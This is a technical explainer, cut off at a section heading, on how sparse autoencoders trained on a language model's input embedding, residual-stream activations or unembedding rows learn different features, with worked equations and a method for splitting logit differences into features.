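# Sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's unembedding and on its residual stream: why they find different features

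## Where a language model stores vectors for tokens, and what a sparse autoencoder does with them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions picked from a large learned set. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, use SAEs because the learned directions often have a clear meaning, while the individual numbers in a language model's vectors rarely do. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes one direction for words beginning with "w" and another that responds only to apostrophes.

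Most SAEs are trained on activations, the vectors a model computes while processing text. A language model's weights also include fixed vectors for every token, and an SAE can be trained on those too. Comparing the results requires distinguishing these vectors and how the model uses each.

### From token to logit

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually holds 50,000 to 300,000 tokens, according to *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), and each vector in the model is a list of roughly 1,024 to 16,384 numbers. In this report, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the number of entries in each vector.

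*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" as an example. If "cabinet" is a single token, the model looks up its row in the input embedding, W_E, a table with V rows and d columns. That row becomes the starting vector at the last position of the prompt. The row is the same in every text that contains the token, so the starting vector contains no information about the word "keys".

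Then come the layers. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to the current one, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately. Both kinds compute an output from the current vector and add it on, leaving the old vector in the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After layer ℓ it equals

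r_ℓ = W_E[cabinet] + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. So in the upper layers, the vector at "cabinet" can encode that the sentence's subject is plural, which the row for "cabinet" could not.

After the last layer the model normalizes the vector, which mostly means bringing it to a standard scale. The result is the final hidden state, h. The unembedding, W_U, is another table with V rows and d columns, and the model takes the dot product of h with every one of its rows. For a token v with row w_v this gives the token's score, or logit:

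logit(v) = h · w_v

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(h · w_v) / Σ_u exp(h · w_u)

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Dividing p(are) by p(is) cancels their shared denominator and leaves exp(h · (w_are − w_is)), so the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" exactly when the hidden state h has a positive dot product with the difference between the two unembedding rows, w_are − w_is.

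Elhage and colleagues argue that the unembedding does not simply undo the input embedding, even though W_E and W_U both hold one row per token. In their example, a transformer with no layers, the starting row goes straight to the unembedding, so the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which. The input row for "Barack" must then have a large dot product with the output row for "Obama", without needing any special relation to the output row for "Barack". Full-size models keep this direct path and add their layers' contributions to it. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) similarly say that W_E should supply vectors that the layers can compute with, while W_U has to distinguish tokens using the final hidden state.

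### What papers mean by "embedding"

The literature uses "embedding" for at least three of these vectors, which causes confusion. Lopardo and colleagues call W_E the input embedding. Elhage and colleagues note that residual-stream vectors are often called "embeddings" too, but they avoid the term because the stream also carries information about tokens at other positions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the "embedding" of a context x and γ(y) for the "unembedding" of a word y. Their λ(x) enters the softmax directly through its product with γ(y), so it is the final hidden state, not a row of W_E. *All or None* (2024) follows the same usage, and *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "final-layer embedding".

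From here on the words are these:

| Term | What it is | Changes with the surrounding text? | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding row | A token's row of W_E | No | Token embedding |
| Residual-stream activation | The running vector at one position, after some layer | Yes | Hidden state, embedding |
| Final hidden state | The residual stream after the last layer and final normalization | Yes | Context embedding, final-layer embedding |
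| Unembedding row, or readout row | A token's row of W_U | No | Unembedding vector, row of the LM head |

### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the feature directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks but warned that it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a definition that requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to still recover the value of each feature to a stated accuracy. Recovery is possible because features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any given vector, so overlapping features seldom interfere with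 each other. Superposition is one proposed reason why single neurons are hard to interpret. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a vector really is a sum of a few overlapping directions, one would like to get the directions back from a large collection of such vectors. An SAE attempts this with an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an input vector x of length d first goes through the encoder,

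z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and the b terms are learned offsets. The code z has one entry per feature, and it is usually much longer than x. The decoder then builds a reconstruction,

x̂ = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n

The vector d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The matching row of W_enc is the feature's encoder direction, along which the SAE detects the feature. The n decoder directions make up the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on vectors of 512 numbers. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on GPT-4.

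Training adjusts all the weights to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

averaged over the training vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which makes every active feature cost something, and λ sets the price. This only works if the directions have a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could double every d_i and halve every z_i, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and cuts the penalty in half. Cunningham and colleagues normalize their directions for exactly this reason.

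The L1 penalty also makes the code's active entries too small. Suppose x is a single unit-length direction multiplied by 2, and the offsets are zero. The loss is then (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2, a little below the true value of 2. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK rule, under which the encoder keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero. Because k fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no penalty and consists only of the reconstruction error.

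A low loss does not prove that the features are the right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a direction next to every possible input, yet explain nothing. In a less artificial example, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

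### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has d = 2 and three features, with unit directions at angles of 120°:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of them have dot product −1/2. Let the encoder directions equal the decoder directions, and set the offsets to zero.

Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, so x = (2, 0). The dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers come from overlap between the directions. ReLU sets them to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. Shi and colleagues show that the reconstruction is exact whenever only one of the three features is present, at any strength.

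If feature 2 is also present at strength 1, the input becomes x = (1.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Feature 1 comes out as 1.5 instead of 2, and feature 2 comes out as 0 because interference of −1 from feature 1 cancels its own contribution of 1. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three directions for red, green and blue, and observe that when at most two colours are present, only one combination of strengths gives each point in the plane. A method that searched through pairs of features would therefore find (2, 1, 0), but the encoder in this example misses it because it takes only one dot product per feature. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method because they were concerned that a stronger one might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access.

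When all three colours are present, no method can recover the original amounts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare a dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), to a salmon, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). Both codes perfectly reconstruct the same point, (1/3, 0), but the L1 penalty is λ/3 for the dark red and 7λ/3 for the salmon. The dark red therefore has the lower loss, even if the true colour was salmon. Sparsity is an assumption about the data, and when it fails, the SAE returns a sparse but incorrect code.

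A two-dimensional example exaggerates the difficulty. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among n unit directions in d dimensions is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). This minimum is 1/2 for the example above, but only about 0.03 for 32,768 directions in 1,024 dimensions. The directions in a trained model may well overlap more than this minimum.

### Tied models and the logit lens

In an untied model, W_E and W_U are separate matrices and training adjusts each on its own. A tied model has one matrix that does both jobs, so a token's input row and its unembedding row are the same vector. Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that the two embedding matrices make up over 73% of the parameters of Pythia-70M, a small untied model, but only about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2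 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. The Qwen3 family does both, with tied matrices up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones from 8 billion. (Cunningham and colleagues also speak of "tied weights", but they mean an SAE whose encoder and decoder directions are equal, which is a different matter.)

The plain logit lens is a way of looking at the residual stream before the last layer. It takes an intermediate activation, applies the model's final normalization, and multiplies the result by W_U as if the remaining layers did not exist:

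lens logit(v) = normalize(r_ℓ) · w_v

The logit lens gives a score for every token at each layer, which shows how the scores change from layer to layer. It assumes that intermediate activations use the same coordinates as the final hidden state. Lopardo and colleagues note that they often do not, so fitted lenses first learn a correction for each layer.

### The same algorithm on different vectors

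*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a token score leaves out. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a" in Qwen3.5-2B, the logit lens put "bug" about 20 logits above "insect". The context clearly calls for a software defect, but W_U has a single row for both senses of "bug". That row stays the same even though the activations differ between software and insect contexts.

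An SAE can train on either kind of vector. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on residual-stream activations, which yields residual features. Training on the rows of W_U, as He and colleagues did, yields readout features. An SAE can also train on the rows of W_E. All of these vectors have d entries, and so do the feature directions, so a researcher can compute the angle between a residual feature and a readout feature.

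It is less obvious whether that angle means anything. The SAE's equations depend only on x, not on where x came from or what the model does with it. If two SAEs have the same dictionary size and sparsity rule, systematic differences between their dictionaries must come from the vectors they were trained on. A collection of activations can hold billions of vectors, with common tokens appearing many times in different contexts, whereas W_U has one row per token. The layers also compute with activations, while the model only multiplies a row of W_U with h. The question is how these differences change the features an SAE learns, and when a feature in one dictionary has a counterpart in another.

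## Choosing which vectors to train on, and what each choice can reveal

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to carry the information that "keys" is plural from that token's row of W_E through the layers to the last position, where W_U turns it into a higher score for "are" than for "is". An SAE can find a feature for "plural" at each of these points, but the feature will be different at each one.

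Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs at all three points in Pythia-70M, which has six layers. In W_E they found several features for plural nouns, divided by meaning. One is strongest for people and organizations ("women", "teachers", "companies"), and another for objects ("lamps", "trucks", "screws"). In W_U they found features for verbs, divided by number. One is strongest for "is", "includes" and "proposes", and another for "are", "have" and "do", along with the French "sont" and the Portuguese "são".

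In between, they trained SAEs on the vectors that each attention and MLP layer adds to the residual stream, because they consider the stream itself a mixture that is harder to interpret. One feature in the fifth layer's attention output marks a plural main subject. In sentences like "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", it is active on every token after "birds", including "looking", which is neither singular nor plural.

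| Train on | One training vector for each | Question it suits | Example from Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of W_E | Vocabulary entry | What does this token bring in? | "women", "teachers" and similar plural nouns |
| Activations in the layers | Position in a text | What has the model worked out here? | The main subject of this sentence is plural |
| Rows of W_U | Vocabulary entry | Which tokens' scores rise or fall together? | "are", "have", "do" |

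He and colleagues, for instance, chose the rows of W_U because they wanted to explain token scores.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also tested whether changing the features would change the model's choice of verb. They paired sentences such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", and set the people feature on the plural noun to its value on the singular one. The model's preference for singular over plural verbs, measured on 367 verb pairs, then moved 53% of the way to its level in the singular sentence. The reverse change moved it only 11% of the way. Nearly all the number features they found in W_E mark the plural, both in Pythia-70M and in the larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the singular seems to be the default in these models. A search of such a dictionary for a "singular noun" feature would find almost nothing, although the models handle singular nouns without trouble.

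### One vector per vocabulary entry, or one per position

Let e(v) be the squared error with which an SAE reconstructs the row of token v. Each token has one row, however common it is, so training on either matrix minimizes the plain average (ignoring any sparsity penalty)

(1/V) Σ_v e(v)

Training on activations averages over positions in a text. If token v makes up a share p(v) of the text, and ē(v) is the average error at the positions where v is the current token, the SAE minimizes

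Σ_v p(v) ē(v)

Each of the V tokens in the vocabulary has weight 1/V in the unembedding matrix and weight p(v), its share of the text, in the activation data. A token therefore counts V · p(v) times as much in the activation data as in the matrix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one that makes up 5% of the text counts 50,000 × 0.05 = 2,500 times as much.

Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) report in *Zipfian Whitening* that "the" makes up 5.89% of English text, while "isotropy" occurs about 3.5 times in 100 million words. If each word is one token, the training data for an SAE trained on 100 million positions would contain nearly six million activations for "the" and three or four for "isotropy". Yokoi and colleagues also drew 50 words from the vocabulary and 50 from running text. The first sample contains "rubato", "collard" and "skookum", while the second contains "the" several times.

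Weighting the rows by frequency also moves their mean, because word vectors tend to cluster by frequency. This matters for an SAE, which encodes each vector relative to an offset. He and colleagues, for example, subtract the plain mean of the unembedding rows before training. Yokoi and colleagues compared plain and frequency-weighted averages on GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers. They centred the vectors, rescaled them to spread equally in every direction, and used them to judge how similar two sentences are. The score was 52.2 with plain averages and 66.9 with frequency-weighted ones. Their experiment involved no SAE, but it gives a reason to try both weightings before drawing strong conclusions from a dictionary trained on W_E or W_U.

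An experiment can separate the effect of token weighting from the effect of context. Pythia adds no position information to its starting vectors, so before the first layer the activation at "cabinet" is the row of W_E for "cabinet". An SAE trained on these starting vectors is therefore trained on the same V vectors as one trained on W_E, but in different proportions. Any difference between the two dictionaries beyond the usual variation between training runs would come from token frequency alone.

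### Rare tokens, word senses and facts about the sentence

Suppose an SAE has room for one more feature, and that a feature lowers the squared error of every token it represents by the same amount, δ. The new feature could represent "the", which makes up 5% of the text, or a group of ten related rare tokens that each make up one millionth of it. If the SAE is trained on activations, a feature for "the" lowers the average error by 0.05δ and a feature for the group lowers it by 0.00001δ, so the feature for "the" reduces the error 5,000 times as much. If the SAE is trained on the unembedding matrix, where each of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary counts once, the reductions are δ/50,000 for "the" and 10δ/50,000 for the group, so the group feature reduces the error ten times as much.

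Public SAEs show the first half of this pattern. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a set trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and estimated that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. The most common tokens have their own features. Less common ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning, and the SAE reconstructs them less accurately. In layer 8, 24% of the features did not respond to any token presented alone. A minority also did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found the meanings of these features more interesting.

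They proposed to give each token its own learned vector, T[t], and add it to the reconstruction:

x̂ = b_pre + z₁d₁ + … + z_n d_n + T[t]

T[t] starts out as the activation that token t produces when only the start-of-text marker precedes it, so the features only have to account for what the context changes. These SAEs reached the same reconstruction error with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for the TopK version, though Dooms and Wilhelm call a sample of that size preliminary. The table T has one vector per vocabulary entry, just as W_E does, so their method effectively splits each activation into a context-free part and a remainder.

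An SAE's ability to separate a word's senses depends more on whether its training vectors vary with context than on how they are weighted. "Bug" has a single row in the unembedding, so an SAE trained on rows can at best represent both senses in one code. An SAE trained on residual-stream activations can learn a separate feature for each sense because the activations vary with context. Frequency still matters, because a sense that accounts for one in a thousand uses of a word gets only a thousandth of that word's weight in the training data.

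Other features cannot appear in W_E or W_U. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 small SAEs, the two most frequently active features tracked how far into the context the current position was. Another, active about 20% of the time, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as series of dates or chapter numbers. Repetition and position in the text are not properties of a vocabulary entry, which is all that a row of either matrix represents. The plural subject at "looking" is missing from both matrices for the same reason.

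Training on a matrix has the advantage of covering every token, and the result does not depend on which texts the researcher collected.

### Dictionaries of the input embedding

Researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors well before they trained SAEs on language models. The word2vec method (2013) learned two vectors for each word, an input vector for the word itself and an output vector for predicting it near other words, much as an untied model learns W_E and W_U. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), Arora and co-authors wrote each word vector as a combination of at most five of about 2,000 directions. They argued that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. *SPINE* (2018) trained a sparse autoencoder on word2vec and GloVe vectors to get dimensions that people could interpret.

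Joseph Miller trained a dictionary of about 2,000 features on an input embedding, and in it "deaf" splits into a feature for hearing and a feature for disability. Unlike the parts of "bug", these usually apply at once, so a single row for the word loses little.

Jake Mendel (jake_mendel on LessWrong) doubts that superposition explains such results. In the usual account, some part of the model computes a feature and then writes it into a space that many features share. Nothing comes before the embedding matrix W_E, so it can't be storing the results of an earlier computation. The vectors also have a sparse description from the start, because each one is a row of W_E, and a dictionary that lists the rows reconstructs every vector with one active feature and no error. Mendel finds this description unsatisfactory because the rows are not arbitrary and training clearly puts some structure into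 them. But describing that structure as a sum of shared features would need a different justification from the one that applies to activations.

Mendel adds that SAEs on the embedding do well partly because the dataset is "deceptively small". An SAE with at least as many features as there are tokens can store every row without learning what the rows have in common. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on activations, with 131,072 features, could do this for a vocabulary of 50,000. A low reconstruction error on W_E is therefore evidence of shared structure only if the dictionary is much smaller than the vocabulary. Solinsky and Pakhomov used 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens, and 32,768 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 128,000.

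Mendel proposed two experiments:

- Replace the SAE with basis pursuit, an exact method for finding sparse codes that is affordable on so few vectors, and weight tokens by frequency. Then see how small the error gets and whether it shrinks over the course of pretraining.
- Pretrain GPT-2 from scratch with a random W_E that never changes, and measure how much worse the model becomes.

If the random embedding does a lot of damage and the sparse-coding error does not approach zero, Mendel would conclude that W_E contains important structure that superposition does not describe, possibly tokens arranged in circles. A follow-up comment mentions work from Jacob Andreas's lab that is close to the reverse of the second experiment, in which networks with random weights learned some algorithmic tasks when only their embeddings were trained.

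The evidence so far is inconclusive. Solinsky and Pakhomov's dictionaries explained 95.8% of the variance for Gemma and 94.3% for Llama. The unexplained 4% to 6% could be noise, structure of another kind, or the result of limiting the number of features. Solinsky and Pakhomov also seem to have taken their test vectors from running text. If so, common tokens dominate both explained-variance figures.

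Results from static word vectors give Mendel's doubt some support. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on GloVe vectors and on random vectors with the same mean and variance. The GloVe vectors were easier to encode sparsely than the random ones, but the advantage was smaller than for artificial data built from sparse features, which was much easier to encode than its random counterpart.

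The verb experiments test only whether the layers use a particular direction. If changing a plural feature on a noun shifts the verb, they must be using it, whether or not the whole row is a sparse sum.

Besides W_E, researchers can get context-free vectors from the first MLP layer. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that in Pythia-70M this layer runs in parallel with the first attention layer, so its output depends only on the current token. They found plural-noun features there too. *Successor Heads* (2023) trained an SAE with 512 features at a similar point, on tokens' vectors after the first MLP, and looked for features shared by number tokens with the same value modulo 10. These datasets still have one vector per token, but the model has already done some computation on it.

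### Which layer of the residual stream

Training a residual SAE also requires choosing a layer. After the first layer, the stream at "cabinet" is still the embedding matrix's row for "cabinet" plus a few additions. After the last layer, the vector is used only to produce logits through W_U, so information that does not affect the next token is no longer useful. Features in the middle layers can describe the text without being closely tied to the embedding matrix or W_U.

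Gao and colleagues avoided the end of the model because they wanted a layer with many features that was not yet "specialized for next-token predictions". They chose layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small and a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. In an early trial, SAEs trained on the last layer of GPT-2 small gave qualitatively worse results.

A comparison of layers in GPT-2 small shows that the best layer depends on the purpose. Features from earlier layers are easier to explain as short patterns of tokens. Later layers do better on tests of whether a single feature tracks a known property of the text, such as its language or sentiment, and each of their features affects fewer logits. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing a layer. Relative to the variation in the activations, it rises through most of the network and then falls in the last two layers, yet replacing the activations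 with their reconstructions harms the model's predictions most at the end of the network.

Late-layer activations still carry information about the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm took the last activation from each of 38,000 prompts and compared it with the activations that single tokens produce alone at the same layer. The prompt's own last token was often among the closest matches at every depth they tested. Gao and colleagues found a related division among their features. About a quarter of the features lie mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and each of these responds to fewer than 100 different tokens, while some of the others respond to as many as 1,000. The shift from representing the current token to predicting the next one is therefore gradual, and a dictionary trained on one layer usually contains features of both kinds. A later section explains how to tell them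 apart.

A feature also doesn't necessarily stay active in later layers once it appears. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on activations from all layers. They found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, although they had expected features to stay active after switching on. The layer could differ from token to token, and the variance in the active layer was about 100 times larger across many tokens than for a single token. An SAE trained only on layer 8 can therefore miss a feature at one token and detect it at another. The problem seems smaller in larger models, where adjacent layers are more similar and more features stay active across several of them.

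### Features that random models also have

If common tokens can dominate a dictionary by sheer repetition, some residual features may have little to do with what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions:

- the trained model;
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
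- a copy with the original W_E and W_U but random weights everywhere else;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random starting vector.

Each SAE saw 100 million tokens of text, kept 32 features active at a time, and had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. For 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from examples of text that activated the feature, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples also activated it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

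A fully random model still gives "trainers" the same starting vector every time, and the control removes only this consistency. Explanations failed in the control, so the random models' high scores must depend on recurring token vectors. The individual features are consistent with this. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one layer-12 feature responded to the word "trainers" and a layer-16 feature to "Fest". In the trained model, a layer-8 feature was active on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

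Random layers can pass such features on without having learned anything. If x = z₁d₁ + … + z_n d_n, multiplying it by any matrix M gives

Mx = z₁(Md₁) + … + z_n(Md_n)

A purely linear layer would keep the same sparse code and change only the directions. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random MLPs also produced outputs that were easy to encode sparsely, even from unstructured inputs. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

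Reconstruction error did not reliably separate trained models from random ones either. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that their SAEs explained about as much variance in an untrained Pythia-70M as in the trained one. Heap and colleagues found a better measure, the entropy of a feature's activity across tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread over more of them. This entropy rose with depth in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones, where features responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and could still be explained accurately. Heap and colleagues recommend training the same SAE on a random copy of the model to see which kinds of features appear even when the model has learned nothing. They do not conclude that SAEs on trained models find only token statistics.

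The same check works differently for the matrices because the rows of a random W_E are independent noise. Each row also occurs only once, so neither repetition nor similarity leads an SAE to put "women" and "teachers" under one feature.

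## Training a dictionary on the unembedding rows

The unembedding rows for "defect", "flaw", "fault" and "bug" share a direction in Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Sparse Readout Prism (SRP), a method from He and colleagues, uses an SAE to find such directions, then uses them to explain why a model scores one token above another.

### From rows to readout features

The procedure has five steps:

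1. Compute the mean row μ of W_U and subtract it from every row.
2. Divide each centred row by its length, a_v = ‖w_v − μ‖, to get the training vector x_v = (w_v − μ) / a_v.
3. Train a TopK SAE on these vectors, so that each row uses at most k features. The main experiments set k to 256.
4. Multiply each row's coefficients by a_v to restore the original scale.
5. Keep whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct as a residual vector, r_v.

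With D features in the dictionary, every row then satisfies

w_v = μ + z_{v,1} d₁ + z_{v,2} d₂ + … + z_{v,D} d_D + r_v

Subtracting μ from every row doesn't change the model's predictions, because it lowers every logit by the same amount, h · μ, which does not affect the softmax. Dividing each row by its length keeps long rows from dominating training. Without this step, a row twice as long would contribute four times the squared error for the same relative error.

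The main part of the loss is the ordinary reconstruction error,

L_row = (1/d) · average of ‖x_v − x̂_v‖² over the sampled rows

Half of the sampled rows come from the vocabulary at random. The other half favours tokens that the model often predicts. To find these, He and colleagues ran the model on 2,000 English passages and counted how often each token was among the eight highest-ranked predictions. If c(v) is token v's share of the counts and e(v) is its reconstruction error, the SAE minimizes

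Σ_v [ ½ · (1/V) + ½ · c(v) ] e(v)

This sampling is a compromise between a plain average over tokens and a frequency-weighted one. Training runs for 20,000 steps of 4,096 rows, so each of Qwen3.5-2B's 248,320 rows appears about 165 times in the random half alone, and rare tokens still get a fair amount of training. But a token that the model predicts mainly in Chinese text gets very little weight from the English half, so the dictionary depends slightly on the choice of texts.

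### Why equal row errors can give unequal logit errors

If the SAE reconstructs w_v with error r_v, the token's logit changes by h · r_v. The size of this change depends on the direction of r_v as well as its length.

The errors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) in an unembedding row both have a squared length of 0.01, so the row loss penalizes them equally. For a hidden state h = (10, 1), however, the first changes the logit by 1 and the second by 0.1. Averaged over many hidden states, the squared logit error from a row error r is rᵀCr, where C is the average of hhᵀ. Errors along directions in which hidden states tend to be large therefore change the logits most.

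The same problem arises when an SAE reconstructs hidden states instead of rows. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of a readout that multiplies one direction of the hidden state by 100 and another by 1. An error along the first direction then adds 10,000 times as much to the squared logit error as an equal error along the second.

He and colleagues add a second loss to deal with this. They collect final hidden states from English text, and for each state h they find the token v* to which the original W_U gives the highest logit. The added term penalizes the relative error in that logit:

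L_logit = average of ( h · r_{v*} / h · w_{v*} )² over the hidden states

A small floor under the denominator prevents division by zero. The term has a small weight, which rises to 0.001 late in training. The full loss also slightly penalizes large coefficients. In a trial on Qwen3.5-9B, raising the weight late in training reduced the error on selected logits without changing the explained variance of the rows. The SAE's errors seem to have moved into directions that the hidden states seldom use.

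But more accurate logits do not guarantee better features. Xiao and Wilson built artificial data from 16 known directions and trained SAEs on it in several coordinate systems. The SAEs recovered the directions best in the coordinates where the data was originally sparse. On one dataset, the average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.84 with the readout's scaling removed and 0.50 with it left in. On another, it was 0.48 with the scaling removed and 0.84 with it left in. Nobody knows in advance which coordinates suit a real unembedding, and this is a reason to keep the weight of the logit loss small.

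### Splitting a logit difference into features

Multiplying the decomposition of a row by a hidden state h gives the token's logit:

h · w_v = h · μ + Σ_i z_{v,i} (h · d_i) + h · r_v

For two tokens A and B, subtracting one such equation from the other removes the term with μ:

h · (w_A − w_B) = Σ_i (z_{A,i} − z_{B,i}) (h · d_i) + h · (r_A − r_B)

Each term in the sum is one readout feature's contribution, in logits. It is the difference between the feature's coefficients for A and B, multiplied by the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction. Either factor can be negative. For example, a feature for insects may have a larger coefficient for "insect" than for "bug", but it still favors "bug" if the hidden state points away from the feature's direction.

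For the prompt about the programmer and the crash, Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The feature contributions add up to +20.43 and the residual is −0.06:

20.37 = 20.43 − 0.06

A softmax over these scores would make "bug" about 700 million times as probable as "insect". The largest contributions come from features about software defects. One has "defect", "flaw" and "fault" among its top tokens, another has "crash" and "panic", and a third covers forms of "debug".

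The residual isn't always this small. After "The child watched a tiny crawling", the same model scores "bug" 7.7 logits above "error". Features for mosquitoes and bees now support "bug", but all the features together account for only 6.2 of those logits, leaving nearly a fifth of the difference unexplained.

The equation holds exactly for any dictionary, even a random one, because r_v is whatever the features leave over. Evidence that the features are good therefore has to come from r_v being small and from the features making sense.

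A researcher could also skip the SAE and look for the vocabulary rows closest to w_bug − w_insect. When He and colleagues tried this, they got mostly spellings: "Bug", "bug", "bugs" and "BUG" on one side, and "insects" on the other. Words that reveal the sense, such as "debug", "glitch" and "flaw", came further down the list, with about half the alignment. For "bug" against "error", the 30 closest rows were all variants or translations of the two words. The SAE puts spelling and meaning into different features, but it doesn't remove the spelling features. Of the 11 features He and colleagues checked for their two "bug" examples, three represented a token's form, such as a single capital letter after a space.

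A score is spread across many features. In Qwen3.5-2B, the median logit difference takes 76 features to cover 80% of the total absolute contribution, and in the other five models of the main comparison it takes 65 to 107. A chart of the ten largest contributions therefore leaves out a good deal of the total.

#### What happens when a feature's direction is removed

If a feature contributes 6 logits, removing its direction from the hidden state might seem certain to lower the score by 6. This is true only if the direction does not overlap with any other part of the score. Write q for w_A − w_B, β_i for z_{A,i} − z_{B,i}, and suppose d_i has length 1. Removing the direction lowers the score by

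(h · d_i)(d_i · q) = (h · d_i) [ β_i + Σ_{j≠i} β_j (d_i · d_j) + d_i · (r_A − r_B) ]

Only the first term in the brackets counts toward the feature's own contribution. For example, let q = 2d₁ + 2d₂, with d₁ · d₂ = 0.5 and h · d₁ = 3. Feature 1 contributes 2 × 3 = 6 logits, but removing its direction lowers the score by 3 × (2 + 1) = 9.

He and colleagues removed the ten largest features for each of about 260 logit differences per model. The features' contributions predicted the resulting drops well, with r² between 0.83 and 0.93 in all six models, while contributions of randomly chosen features predicted almost nothing. A contribution of one logit corresponded to an average drop of 0.96 logits in Ministral-3-8B and 1.3 to 1.7 logits in the three Qwen models. A follow-up on the two smaller Qwen models traced the larger drops to overlap between feature directions. Contributions therefore rank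 features reliably within a score, but their exact sizes depend on how the dictionary divides the row among overlapping directions.

These tests measure how the score depends on a direction in the hidden state. Because they change the hidden state only for the final multiplication with W_U, they don't test how the earlier layers put that direction there.

### How many features, and when a feature is just a token

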